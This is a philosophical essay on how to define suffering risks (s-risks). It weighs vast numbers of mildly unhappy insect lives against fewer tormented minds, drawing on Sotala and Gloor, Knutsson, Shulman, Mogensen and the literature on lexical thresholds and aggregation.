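| The diffuse case | 1.1 × 10^33 | −10^32 | −10^32 |
| The same insects, with pleasure of 0.012 each | 1.1 × 10^33 | 0 | +10^32 |
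| The diffuse case and 10^35 happy lives | 1.1 × 10^33 | −10^32 | about +10^35 |
| 10^35 happy people with occasional headaches | 10^33 | 0 | +10^35 |

All four futures contain far more gross suffering than Earth's past, since the gross suffering of Earth's insects, measured the same way, comes to about 4.4 × 10^25. If we add up only the net negative lives, the diffuse case qualifies with or without happy lives elsewhere, and the other two futures do not. If we take the balance of the whole future, only the diffuse case without happy lives elsewhere qualifies.

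The early texts don't make clear which measure their writers intended. "All suffering that has existed on Earth" sounds like gross suffering, but Althaus and Gloor's "unhappy beings" suggests whole lives that are bad on balance. A universe containing only mildly unhappy experiences would qualify on any of the three measures, because it has no pleasure to subtract.

Gross suffering has a clear advantage for someone who wants to count the diffuse case. The simple total depends heavily on whether an insect's life is worth −0.001 or +0.001, a difference too small for anyone to measure. The gross total is the same either way, so we would only need to know that insects suffer, and roughly how much, to show that their suffering is astronomical.

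If the total amount of suffering is enough, almost any sufficiently large civilisation would count as a suffering catastrophe, even if all its citizens were delighted to be alive. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, has used headaches to make a similar objection. Counting only net negative lives avoids this problem, because people with good lives and occasional headaches then add nothing to the total.

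But it avoids the problem by ignoring everything that happens in lives that are good on balance. Suppose each of the 10^35 happy people spends one week in agony and the rest of a long life in contentment. None of their lives is net negative, so the simple total is 0, as it was with the headaches. Most people would see a great difference between these two futures, and the difference lies in how severe the suffering is.

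## The view that only severe suffering counts

On the narrower view, a future counts as an s-risk only if it contains severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The concentrated case (10^30 human-like minds with lives worth −100) qualifies, but the diffuse case (10^35 insects with lives worth −0.001) apparently does not.

### The definitions

Sotala and Gloor made severity part of the definition in 2017. They wrote that an s-risk would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) still used Althaus and Gloor's definition, which refers to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering and does not mention severity. His 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst* uses almost the same definition as Sotala and Gloor.

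Knutsson quotes the book's definition and explains it with a thought experiment. He describes a world that is nearly as horrible as possible, in which innocent victims beg to be killed, and then makes it somewhat less horrible. Perhaps fewer beings suffer, or they suffer less severely "but are still in an awful state". Knutsson still counts this as an s-risk. He also counts futures that contain vast severe suffering even if many other beings in them live well.

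He uses the term "personal disaster" for a disaster that befalls one individual, such as bereavement, famine or a serious illness. If we understand the term broadly enough, he writes, s-risks are simply very large numbers of personal disasters. This suggests picking one victim and asking whether what happened was a disaster for that being. By this test, a tormented mind suffered a personal disaster but an insect that was always slightly hungry and slightly cold did not, so a universe of such insects would contain no personal disasters.

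Sotala and Gloor's wording compares severe suffering with all past suffering, including the mild suffering of Earth's insects, so it too may exclude the case of the dictator who torments 10^20 digital minds. Comparing severe suffering only with past severe suffering would be more consistent. The suffering of the dictator's victims would then qualify easily, unless Earth's animals have also suffered severely in vast numbers.

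### Priority to the worst off

Sotala and Gloor describe several moral ideas that would make s-risks especially important. One is prioritarianism, the view that the same benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. If we apply this to all minds in the universe, we should give priority to those in the deepest misery. Future technology might also create states of mind worse than any a human brain can now produce.

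Suppose, for example, that the moral badness of a life is the square of its distance below zero. Raising a mind from −100 to −99.999 then does about 200,000 times as much good as raising an insect from −0.001 to 0, although each gains 0.001. The total badness is 10^34 in the concentrated case and 10^29 in the diffuse case, so the concentrated case is 100,000 times as bad.

But 10^29 is still a large number. The same weighting also reduces the badness of Earth's past insect lives, so the diffuse case remains 25 million times as bad as those lives. With 10^40 insects, the diffuse case would be as bad as the concentrated one. Prioritarianism is a good reason to deal with severe suffering first, but it does not justify ignoring mild suffering.

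### Suffering that nothing can counterbalance

Another idea is that nothing can counterbalance suffering as bad as torture. Sotala and Gloor see this idea in absolute prohibitions on torture and in Pearce's remark that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. They also see it in "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child.

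The idea is that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and that no number of minor pains can be worse than torture. Only the second claim bears directly on the insects.

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) shows how the two claims are connected. The "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that a large enough number of barely net negative lives would be worse than ten billion long lives of pure agony. Many find this very hard to believe, but anyone who relies on simple totals has to accept something similar. By that measure, adding one insect to the diffuse case would make it worse than the concentrated case.

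Suppose instead that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely net negative ones, and that enough barely net negative lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. Mogensen combines these claims with a few further assumptions about how to compare populations and derives a lexical threshold, on which a single tortured life is so bad that no number of happy lives can make up for it. He does not endorse this conclusion and explores ways to avoid it.

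Mild suffering still matters under this argument, because the second premise implies that enough mildly miserable insects could outweigh the happiness of a whole universe. Someone who accepts both premises has a reason to consider torture worse than mild misery, but would still regard vast numbers of mildly miserable lives as very bad.

Mogensen also doubts that the Omelas story supports the idea. Readers sympathise with the citizens who leave, but leaving does nothing for the child. He thinks readers are reacting to the wrong that the citizens do by using her misery for their own benefit. His own reaction changes when he imagines that she lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness does not depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that happiness. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says his own intuition about such cases does not change when nobody is using the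 victim. If Mogensen is right, the story is more relevant to s-risks that people cause for their own gain than to natural ones.

### The ethics of imposing risks

Knutsson draws on work in the ethics of risk to make an argument that does not require adding up anyone's suffering. He assumes that exposing others to a risk always needs a justification, and that it is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if those at risk have not consented, if someone else would benefit, or if the person deciding would benefit. He thinks it is especially wrong to risk great harm to others for a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad.

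Suppose we drive an injured stranger to hospital faster than usual, to save them from chronic pain. This seems right, even though it puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk. We could not justify driving the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson finds all the troubling features in plans to settle space in order to create vast numbers of happy beings. Future beings cannot consent. Creating happy lives would be a pure benefit, because nobody is harmed by never existing. The victims of a terrible future would probably not be the people who would have enjoyed a good one, because such different futures would contain different individuals. The victims would have been put at risk for the sake of people who never existed. Knutsson does not think we can justify this merely by showing that the expected benefits exceed the harms.

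Most of this also applies to the diffuse case. Insects cannot consent and would gain nothing from the settlers' plans, but no insect faces great harm. If our fast driving only threatened to splash pedestrians with a little water, each would have a minor complaint.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that we must justify a risk to each individual who faces it, and Knutsson finds this idea reasonable. If we apply it strictly, any one insect's complaint is the same whether there are ten insects or 10^35. But Knutsson does not disregard numbers altogether, since he thinks it matters whether ten million or ten billion people die.

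### Does suffering in different minds add up?

Some people question or deny that suffering adds up across individuals. Ball (2025), in *Part 2*, a blog post about where he disagrees with most of his readers, argues that only an individual's conscious experience matters morally, and he questions adding up different individuals' pain. A commenter on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, a forum post about whether enough tiny irritations could be worse than one person's torture, makes a similar objection. The commenter argues that suffering exists only within a conscious subject, so specks of dust in different people's eyes do not add up.

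Refusing to add up harms to different beings would rule out the concern about vast numbers of mildly negative lives, but the concern about astronomical amounts of severe suffering also depends on adding up harms in this way. The view that only severe suffering counts therefore needs the more limited claim that mild harms never add up to something as bad as severe ones.

A participant in an online discussion about AI and s-risks argued more modestly that suffering spread thinly across many people does less harm than one would expect from its total, because it breaks no one. This is plausible for humans. A person in continuous pain for a hundred hours can lose their sleep, their job and their hope of recovery, whereas a hundred people who are each in pain for an hour may feel fine by the evening, even though the total hours of pain are the same.

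The simple total, however, adds up the values of whole lives. The −100 for each tormented mind should already include the effects of being broken, so subtracting from the insects' total for this reason would count the same difference twice. The participant was also thinking of a large civilisation in which people still feel some pain. Those people, unlike the insects, would have good lives to return to.

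### A definition that many moral views can share

The best reason to restrict the definition to severe suffering may be practical. Sotala and Gloor want people with different values to share a concern about s-risks, and severe suffering suits that aim. Someone who believes in rights can object that a victim who cannot escape enormous suffering has no meaningful autonomy. Someone who values flourishing or satisfied preferences can point out that such a victim probably has little of either.

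People would agree much less about the insects. A slightly uncomfortable life does not clearly violate any right. Even a utilitarian who adds up tiny harms would first want to know whether an insect's life is slightly bad or slightly good.

Requiring severity also answers the objection about happy people with occasional headaches. Rozas, in *Review of the book*, a review of *Avoiding the Worst*, raises a similar objection to Baumann's definition, but paraphrases that definition without the word "severe". The full definition excludes mild sensations in wonderful lives.

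### Suffering-focused ethics

The severe definition is easy to confuse with suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, in their introduction to these views, say that the main concern is usually severe suffering, but the views they describe differ considerably:

- Strong negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Some want to minimise the total, and others are especially concerned with extreme suffering.
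- Weaker versions also give some importance to happiness, but generally put reducing suffering first.
- Some views combine a duty to reduce suffering with other duties, with rights, or with virtues such as patience.
- Ohlsson's principle of unacceptable trade-offs, from 1979, forbids improving acceptable lives at the cost of someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation.
- Some people give suffering priority in politics but allow other aims in private life.

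A negative utilitarian who wants to minimise total suffering would count every itch, and could consider the diffuse case as bad as the concentrated one. Sotala and Gloor also describe a view on which happiness is the absence of suffering, and mild suffering matters even more. On that view, thirst, boredom and the discomfort of tight shoes all count as suffering, even if we hardly notice them. Ohlsson's principle, by contrast, would not forbid creating the insects, because their discomfort is not unbearable.

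In a well-known objection, the philosopher Thomas Hurka says negative utilitarianism implies that we should create nothing rather than a world with billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom briefly has a toothache. This is a problem for people who want to minimise all suffering, but not for those who care only about extreme suffering.

Conversely, people can use the severe definition without holding a suffering-focused view. A classical utilitarian could use it to identify one kind of bad outcome while also counting milder harms and happiness. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, says that people can even prioritize s-risks without believing that we should only reduce suffering. It might be enough to care about the long-term future and to think that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no comparable reason to create happy ones. Someone who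 gives happiness and suffering equal weight could also prioritize s-risks if they expect the future to go badly enough.

### Where "severe" begins

None of the definitions specifies how bad suffering must be to count as severe. Knutsson and Vinding give the example of someone whose entire family has just been murdered, and note that even worse things happen. They also give weight to the victim's own judgement, for example that the suffering is unbearable or that nothing could make up for it. Some victims cannot make such a judgement because of their species or because they are in too much distress. In those cases, Knutsson and Vinding emphasise that the victim has not accepted the suffering. This explains why severe suffering in animals matters, but not how to recognise it, since an insect has not accepted a mild itch either.

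A vague boundary is not a serious problem if "s-risk" is only a label. A researcher replying to *Question about terminology for lesser X-risks and S-risks* says that we should treat a risk just below the threshold the same as one just above it. That comment was about the amount of suffering, but it seems equally sensible for severity. The vagueness matters more if nothing can counterbalance severe suffering, because an enormous moral difference then depends on where the boundary lies.

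It is also unclear whether "severe" should describe moments or whole lives. DiGiovanni is concerned about lives "dominated by severe suffering", a phrase that would exclude a week of agony in an otherwise happy life. Knutsson's idea of a personal disaster could include that week, but presumably not the pain of touching a hot pan, even if it is briefly intense.

### Insects with painful deaths

Whether the severe view excludes the diffuse case depends partly on whether it is applied to moments or to whole lives. A life worth −0.001 need not be mild throughout. Suppose the minds in the concentrated case live for 80 years and suffer equally throughout. Their lives are worth −100, so each hour is worth about −0.00014. If an insect's life was neutral for a year until seven hours of equally intense suffering before it died, its life would be worth about −0.001.

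The diffuse case therefore has two versions. In the first, every insect is slightly uncomfortable for a year, and in the second, every insect spends its last seven hours in torment. Both have a simple total of about −10^32, but the second contains as many hours of torment as the concentrated case. If "severe" describes moments, the second version is just as much an s-risk.

Even if each insect suffered like this for only one minute as it died, the total would be about 2 × 10^29 years. All the humans who have ever lived have been alive for less than 10^13 years in total, even allowing 80 years each.

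This does not show that any insect can suffer so intensely. Perhaps the worst pain an insect can feel is only a thousandth as intense as human torment. That pain would be severe relative to the insect's own capacity, but mild on a scale common to all beings. Knutsson seems to have a common scale in mind, since he worries that future beings might have a greater capacity for suffering and so suffer more intensely than is now possible. But the definitions do not exclude insects because of their species, and Baumann says that s-risks can involve invertebrates.

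### A name for vast mild misery

If every insect is only slightly uncomfortable, the diffuse case is not an s-risk on this view, and it is unclear how else to classify it. Baumann's 2020 essay compares three possible futures. One has no "(severe) suffering" because of better technology and moral standards, another has about as much suffering as there is now, and the third has suffering on an astronomical scale. If we take the word in brackets literally, ten billion planets of slightly uncomfortable insects would belong in the first future, which is the best of the three. Baumann presumably did not intend this, since the model is meant to be simple.

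The researcher in the terminology discussion suggests "catastrophic suffering risk" for significant suffering that does not amount to an s-risk. The person who asked the question finds this odd because it sounds worse than "suffering risk". Gloor's term "downside risks", which Knutsson mentions in a footnote, is more suitable. It covers events that would cause disvalue on a scale far beyond any precedent, whether or not anyone suffers severely. Someone who thinks 10^35 slightly net negative lives would be a catastrophe could call their possibility a downside risk and still reserve "s-risk" for severe suffering.

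## The view that an s-risk must be large compared with other expected suffering

The early definition of s-risks compares future suffering with all the suffering in Earth's past. Carl Shulman objects that this threshold is far too low for a civilisation spread across the stars. Counting only severe suffering would still leave it too low, because if even a tiny fraction of an enormous population suffered severely, that would be a lot of people.

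### One headache per 100 billion people

Shulman imagines a civilisation that spans galaxies and uses most of their stars. Life there is nearly perfect, except that each year one person in 100 billion gets a headache. With 10^30 people, that makes 10^19 headaches a year, or 100 million for every human who has lived so far. He then imagines the same civilisation with everyone being tortured all the time. Under the early definition, both futures are s-risks.

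Suppose a headache lasts a day and is as bad as an average day in a predominantly unhappy 80-year life that scores −1. Each headache is then worth about −0.00003, and a year of headaches comes to about 3.4 × 10^14 units of suffering. If the torture victims are as badly off as the minds in the concentrated case, at −100 per life, a year of torture comes to about 1.2 × 10^30 units, roughly 4 × 10^15 times as much as the headaches.

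A population of 10^30 is rather small for this example, since it would need only about 100,000 stars. If we count the suffering of Earth's insects, the headaches of 10^30 people would take about 12 billion years to match Earth's past suffering. With the same number of people per star, a civilisation that used 10^18 stars could have 10^43 people, and their headaches would exceed that total within a day.

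Anyone who gives even a little weight to happiness could consider the first future extremely good. Shulman argues that even someone who cares only about suffering should almost ignore the headaches, as long as neither future is vanishingly unlikely. If both futures have the same population, lowering the chance of universal torture by one in a trillion would prevent thousands of times as much expected suffering as curing every headache.

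The same problem arises if we replace the headaches with torture. If one person in 100 billion were tortured, a population of 10^30 would have 10^19 victims, which is severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A commenter mentioned that some people who work on s-risks hold lexical views. Shulman answered that they too would pay almost no attention to such a future compared with one in which one person in a hundred or a thousand was tortured. One in a hundred would be 10^28 victims, a billion times as many.

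### The parallel with existential risk

Bostrom's definition of existential risk avoids this problem because it requires a loss to be drastic relative to humanity's potential. Shulman shows what would happen if we measured losses against Earth's past instead. Delaying space settlement by a few minutes might mean that humanity settled one fewer star system. At 10^25 minds per star, that system could have supported 100 trillion minds for every human who has lived so far, so the delay would count as an enormous catastrophe.

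Yet the civilisation would still have almost all of its 10^20 star systems. Shulman calls such losses "nano-x-risks" and thinks it would be absurd to class them with extinction, or with a fall from 10^20 systems to 10^9. He notes that Bostrom had considered such delays and argued that they matter far less than existential risks, at least for utilitarians.

One reply is that people with suffering-focused views find the term "existential risk" just as frustrating. The term groups human extinction with a permanent dystopia, and these are similarly important only if the main thing at stake is the good that humanity would have achieved.

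This criticism of Bostrom's term is fair, but it does not justify the early definition of s-risks. If anything, it supports Shulman's point that a category should not mix trivial and enormous amounts of whatever its users care about. Shulman wanted a definition that would let people broadly agree that a future in which an s-risk occurs is bad and not a utopia. Failing that, he wanted any event that met the definition to be of the highest importance in the history of suffering.

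### The revised definition

The Center on Long-Term Risk now defines s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", by which it means significant relative to expected future suffering. To find the expected suffering, we multiply the amount in each possible future by the probability of that future and add the results.

Only "action-relevant" suffering counts towards this expectation. DiGiovanni explains the phrase as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control, and *s risks fates worse than extinction* describes it as preventable suffering. Without this restriction, suffering that nobody could affect might make every s-risk look insignificant. For example, if regions of the universe beyond our reach contained 10^40 units of suffering, the concentrated case would increase that amount by only a hundred-millionth.

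Gloor, who co-wrote the paper that contains the definition, takes it to require suffering that is both astronomical in scope, for instance by exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far, and significant compared with other sources of expected suffering. The first requirement is still useful. If we expected the future to contain almost no suffering, a single famine could meet the second requirement, but it would be too small to be an s-risk.

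He gave two reasons for the change in a 2022 comment on MichaelA's post about suffering catastrophes. First, calling a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches an "s-risk" could suggest that we ought to prevent that whole future. The Center had never meant this, but over the years many people had told its staff that the old definition put them off. Second, if the term covers outcomes that are not a plausible priority even for people strongly focused on suffering, s-risks in general may seem unimportant.

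Gloor thinks that s-risks in the new sense are unlikely to be negligible on most views that give priority to the long-term future. He allows a possible exception for views on which a utopia is as good as a dystopia is bad. S-risks could also be negligible in practice if very bad futures are extremely improbable or if nobody can find a way to prevent them.

The headaches no longer qualify unless universal torture is almost inconceivably unlikely, because even at a probability of one in a trillion, it would contribute thousands of times as much expected suffering as the headaches could. But an s-risk can still come true in a future that many people would welcome. Gloor gives the example of a vast population in which 99% of people are very well off and 1% suffer greatly, a future that some moral views would rate as very good and worth bringing about. The new definition therefore comes closer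 to meeting Shulman's second wish than his first.

### The old and new tests compared

Suppose there is a 1% chance of the concentrated case and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no other suffering that we could affect. The expected suffering is then

0.01 × 10^32 = 10^30 units.

Suppose settlers might take insects to 10^4 planets, instead of the 10^10 in the diffuse case. Each planet still adds 10^22 units of suffering, for a total of 10^26. This is 25 times the total for Earth's past but only a ten-thousandth of the expected suffering. It therefore passes the old test, if 25 times is enough to "vastly exceed" Earth's past, but fails the new one.

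The table compares this with two larger diffuse futures:

| Planets with insects | Total suffering | Compared with Earth's past | Compared with expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^26 | 25 times | 1/10,000 |
| 10^6 | 10^28 | 2,500 times | 1/100 |
| 10^10 (the full diffuse case) | 10^32 | 25 million times | 100 times |

A million planets would pass the old test more clearly, but it is unclear whether they would pass the new one, because the Center does not specify how large a share is significant. The full diffuse case easily passes both tests, as does the concentrated case, which would bring a hundred times as much suffering as we expected.

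The insects on 10^4 planets fail the new test because there are too few of them, not because their suffering is mild. If 10^24 human-like minds suffered torment worth −100 each, the total would also be 10^26 and would also fail. That is ten trillion victims for every human who has lived so far. Most people would be surprised that this was not an s-risk, and on the view that only severe suffering counts, it clearly would be one. The best answer is that it would still be terrible, but a 1% chance of a million times as many victims is a much bigger problem.

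The Center's own illustration, the future with 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones, may also fail the new test. The revised paper still presents this as an s-risk, but if each unhappy life is worth −1, the total is only a hundred-thousandth of the expected suffering in this example. The illustration passes only if the unhappy lives are much worse than that or if we expect much less suffering from other causes.

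All these comparisons put mild and severe suffering on one scale. Someone who believes in a lexical threshold might instead compare severe suffering only with other severe suffering. The full diffuse case would then count for nothing if no insect suffered severely.

### What should we compare?

The definition can be read in several ways. One is to ask how much our expectation of future suffering would rise if we learned that an event was going to happen. As one commenter pointed out, this gives the wrong answer for catastrophes that are almost certain. If the concentrated case were 99% likely, expected suffering would already be 9.9 × 10^31, and certainty would raise it by only about 1%, so the torment of 10^30 minds would not count as an s-risk.

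The commenter suggested that it may be more natural to compare the suffering an event would cause with the suffering we expect from other causes. This solves the problem, since a catastrophe being more probable no longer raises the threshold it has to meet.

It is also unclear whether an unlikely event should count for less. Gloor agrees that the definition is probably best understood as leaving open how likely s-risks are. But he adds that one could compare sources of suffering by multiplying each one's probability by its size. Then a 1% chance of the full diffuse case would contribute 10^30 units, as much as the 1% chance of the concentrated case. A one-in-a-billion chance would contribute only 10^23, and the diffuse case would fail the test despite its size. Gloor does not think the definition is rigorous enough to withstand much scrutiny, but regards it as a useful "pointer".

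### Dependence on other risks

Even if we settle on one reading, people with different expectations about the future will disagree about which outcomes are s-risks. Suppose someone thinks the chance of the concentrated case is one in 100 million instead of 1%. Expected suffering then falls to 10^24. The suffering of the insects on 10^4 planets is still 10^26, but it is now a hundred times greater than expected suffering, so it counts as an s-risk. The more likely we think extreme torment is, the fewer other outcomes will count as s-risks.

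Whether this is a defect depends on what the term is for. Someone deciding which risks to work on has to consider probabilities anyway, and should care less about the insects if something a million times worse has a 1% chance of happening. But the comparison makes the term awkward for describing outcomes. Two people could agree on every detail of a possible future and still disagree about whether it would be an s-risk, because they disagree about how likely a different future is. The term "existential risk" has a similar complication, because some popular definitions of it are also based on expected value, according to *Democratising Risk*.

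The restriction to suffering that we can influence has similar effects. Suppose astronomers discovered insects living on ten billion planets that our descendants could reach, with the same total suffering as the diffuse case. Expected suffering would rise from 10^30 to about 10^32. Before the discovery, an event that tormented 10^28 minds would have equalled all expected suffering. Afterwards it would equal only about 1%, and might no longer count as an s-risk. If we then learned that no spacecraft could ever reach those planets, the event would count as an s-risk again.

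The definition works best if a few possible events account for much of the suffering we expect. DiGiovanni states this assumption explicitly and compares the alternative to mental illness. If most mental illnesses have no common root cause, someone who wants to improve mental health may have to choose among separate treatments for many conditions. Similarly, if 10,000 unrelated causes each contributed 10^26 units of expected suffering, the total would be 10^30, but each cause would account for only a ten-thousandth of it. Perhaps none would be an s-risk, even though together they would be as bad in expectation as a 1% chance of a single event causing 10^32 units of suffering.

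Nobody knows whether most future suffering will come from the most extreme outcomes or from a broader distribution. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, an invitation to a fellowship on s-risks starting in early 2026, lists this as an open question.

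## Can enough mild suffering be worse than severe suffering?

If we add up the value of all the lives, the diffuse case (10^35 insects with lives worth −0.001 each) is exactly as bad as the concentrated case (10^30 human-like minds with lives worth −100 each). Many people find this impossible to believe. Some of them hold that no number of slightly net negative lives could be worse than the concentrated case, or even than one life of torment.

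That is a claim about every number, however large. Someone could reject it and still think that 10^35 insects are too few.

### Lives for headaches

Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, asks whether curing enough headaches could matter more than an innocent person's good life. He finds the idea unintuitive but hard to deny, because it seems to follow from four premises:

1. Badness: a headache is bad.
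2. Aggregation: we can add up bads across people.
3. Continuity: for every bad, there is a lesser bad, enough of which would outweigh it.
4. Transitivity: if one thing is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.

According to one argument, enough instances of some lesser bad can outweigh a death, enough instances of a still lesser bad can outweigh those, and so on down to headaches, so enough headaches would be worse than a death. Dorsey avoids this conclusion by rejecting continuity, the assumption that for any bad, enough instances of some lesser bad would outweigh it.

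The philosopher John Broome replied in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010) that the conclusion does not follow from these premises. A series of bads could have intensities of 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 50. Enough of each could outweigh the one before, as continuity requires, but the series would never reach 50, let alone the intensity of a headache. In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* (2025), Broome finds the same mistake in an argument by Larry Temkin that runs from torture to the discomfort of a hangnail.

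If the reductions in severity keep getting smaller, the series may never reach mild headaches. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that a finite series of steps leads from the severe suffering to the headaches and that at every step a large enough increase in numbers outweighs the reduction in severity.

Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, accepts Broome's correction but regards the gap as a formal glitch, since we can write out such a series. His series starts with an early death, continues with serious migraines seven days a week, then six, then five, and ends with one barely noticeable headache that lasts a minute. Ten people with migraines six days a week seem worse off than one person with migraines every day, and a hundred people with migraines five days a week seem worse off than those ten. By transitivity, the hundred are also worse off than the one.

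### A sequence of 110 steps

The same argument works for the insects. The sequence starts with one being at intensity 100, like a mind in the concentrated case. Each step doubles the number of beings and cuts the intensity by a tenth. All the beings suffer steadily and live equally long, so only the number and the intensity change. After *n* steps there are 2^*n* beings at an intensity of 100 × 0.9^*n*.

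| Step | Number of beings | Intensity | Number × intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 22 | 4.2 million | 9.8 | 4.1 × 10^7 |
| 44 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 0.97 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| 66 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 0.095 | 7.0 × 10^18 |
| 88 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.0094 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| 110 | 1.3 × 10^33 | 0.0009 | 1.2 × 10^30 |

Two beings suffering at intensity 90 seem worse than one at 100, and four at 81 seem worse than two at 90. If every step makes things worse, then by transitivity the suffering of the 1.3 × 10^33 beings at the end is worse than that of the one tormented being at the start. The diffuse case has about 77 times as many beings as the final step, each slightly worse off, so it must be worse still.

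The concentrated case is harder to reach this way. If we started with all 10^30 minds, 110 doublings would give 1.3 × 10^63 beings, about a billion times Newberry's largest estimate of how many digital lives the future could hold. Someone who thinks that doubling the number is enough at each step, but isn't sure that anything less would be, can conclude that the diffuse case is worse than about 77 lives of torment. To show that it is as bad as 10^30 of them, we would have to assume that an increase of about 11% is enough at each step, as the simple total implies.

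Since the example stipulates that the insects' lives are bad, the remaining options are these:

| Response | What it says about the steps | The diffuse case against one life of torment |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the argument | Every step makes things worse | Worse |
| Steeper weighting | Doubling the number isn't always enough | Less bad, but more insects could change that |
| Lexical threshold | At some step, no increase in number is enough | Less bad, however many insects there are |
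| Limited aggregation | Mild harms don't add up against a severe one | We should prevent the torment |
| Denial of transitivity | Every step makes things worse, but the end isn't worse than the start | Not worse |

### Steeper weighting

Squaring the badness of each life, as a prioritarian might, gives extra weight to the worst off. More generally, the importance of suffering could depend on some power *p* of its intensity:

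badness = number of beings × intensity^*p*

With *p* = 1, this is the simple total. With *p* = 2, the diffuse case is still much worse than one life of torment. The two are equally bad at *p* = 7, because 100^7 and 10^35 × 0.001^7 both equal 10^14. At *p* = 8, one life of torment is 100,000 times as bad as the diffuse case.

This view has no lexical threshold, since enough insects would still outweigh the torment, but there might never be enough of them. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering on lexical priority in practice describes such a view, on which no physically possible amount of milder suffering could be worse than one instance of the most extreme suffering. If the universe can hold at most 10^54 beings, this would be true of suffering as mild as the insects' when *p* = 11.

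The drawback appears at the other end of the scale. With *p* = 11, one being at intensity 100 is worse than three at 90, so we should help the one rather than the three, who are suffering almost as intensely. That is uncomfortable, but easier to accept than the claim that no number of beings at 90 could matter as much as one at 100. It is also hard to test, because we have no agreed way to measure intensity on a scale where raising it to a power would be meaningful.

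The essay also describes a weaker view, "lexical in expectation". On this view, the expected amount of extreme suffering is so large that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. If we simply add up suffering, this requires a lot of expected torment, since even a 1% chance of the concentrated case would not outweigh a diffuse case that was certain.

### The repugnant conclusion and its mirror image

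Population ethics has a well-known version of this problem that concerns happiness. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses the conclusion that the existence of many people with a very high quality of life would be worse than the existence of some much larger number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Nebel, in *Totalism without Repugnance*, gives an example with oysters, whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. If we simply add up well-being, enough oysters would be better than ten billion flourishing humans.

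A common response to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that lives barely worth living are better than he makes them sound. Mulgan (2002), in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that this cannot rescue total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, because that view also implies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: enough barely net negative lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Erik Carlson had discussed the same conclusion in 1998. If a life barely worth living is quite pleasant, then a life just below that level is nearly as pleasant, and it seems even stranger that enough such lives could be worse than mass agony.

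With the values used for the two cases, ten billion human lives at −100 total −10^12, and slightly more than 10^15 insect lives at −0.001 have a worse total. Each planet in the diffuse case has 10^19 insects, so by the simple total, one year on one planet is 10,000 times as bad as ten billion human lives of agony.

Some philosophers accept such results. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that opposition to Parfit's original conclusion rests on a bare intuition, which several biases may distort. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about suffering in *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*. People will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, so we should not trust their reactions to much larger numbers. In *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (2022), Magnus Vinding answers that we also neglect intensity.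 Someone who has never been tortured may underestimate torture as badly as they underestimate 10^35. Both points seem right, but the two errors work in opposite directions, so we can't tell from them which way to correct the intuition.

Mogensen offers a different reason to consider accepting the mirror image, the claim that enough mild misery is worse than agony. His argument for a lexical threshold for whole lives has two main premises, and one is that this claim is false. If there is such a threshold, it would apparently be better for everyone to die now than for the future to contain one sufficiently tortured life, however many happy lives came with it. People who find that unacceptable could accept the mirror image, or they could reject the other premise, that enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones.

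He also considers a compromise on which enough mildly bad lives are neither better nor worse than the tortured ones, nor exactly as bad. This softens the result, but it still follows that extinction would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, even if the other lives in that future are wonderful.

### Sharp thresholds

Dorsey's own threshold depends on what he calls global plans, such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player, which shape a person's whole life or a large part of it. He holds that any bad that interferes with such a plan is worse than any number of bads that don't. Death and constant migraines interfere with people's plans, but a mild headache doesn't.

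Schönherr objects to Dorsey's view with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist. We can either let Bob develop headaches that force him to take up the flute, his second choice, or give everyone on Earth headaches almost bad enough to disrupt their most important plans. Dorsey's view implies that we should give everyone headaches to protect Bob's career, which Schönherr finds absurd.

Schönherr argues that the problem remains even if only the loss of every possible project counts. In his revised case, Bob's migraines ruin his whole life, while everyone else would have to give up all but one of their important projects. Doing this to billions of people still seems worse. He also doesn't think that vague boundaries cause the problem. A million people's life plans may clearly survive a month of terrible migraines, yet those migraines are clearly worse than one man having to play the flute.

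On Dorsey's view, the diffuse case would matter less than Bob's flute, since insects presumably have no global plans. But a hen in torment has none either, so the criterion would put her agony below the threshold, along with an insect's slight hunger. People who want to give priority to severe suffering would do better to base the threshold on the suffering itself.

*Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) describes several views on which some suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Justin Klocksiem, for instance, defends a threshold between "discomfort" and "genuine pain". Pain can increase gradually above this threshold, but even slight genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort. Vinding suggests imagining that discomfort involves one brain circuit and that genuine pain also involves a second. Even very faint activity in the second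 circuit would then be a step from nothing to something.

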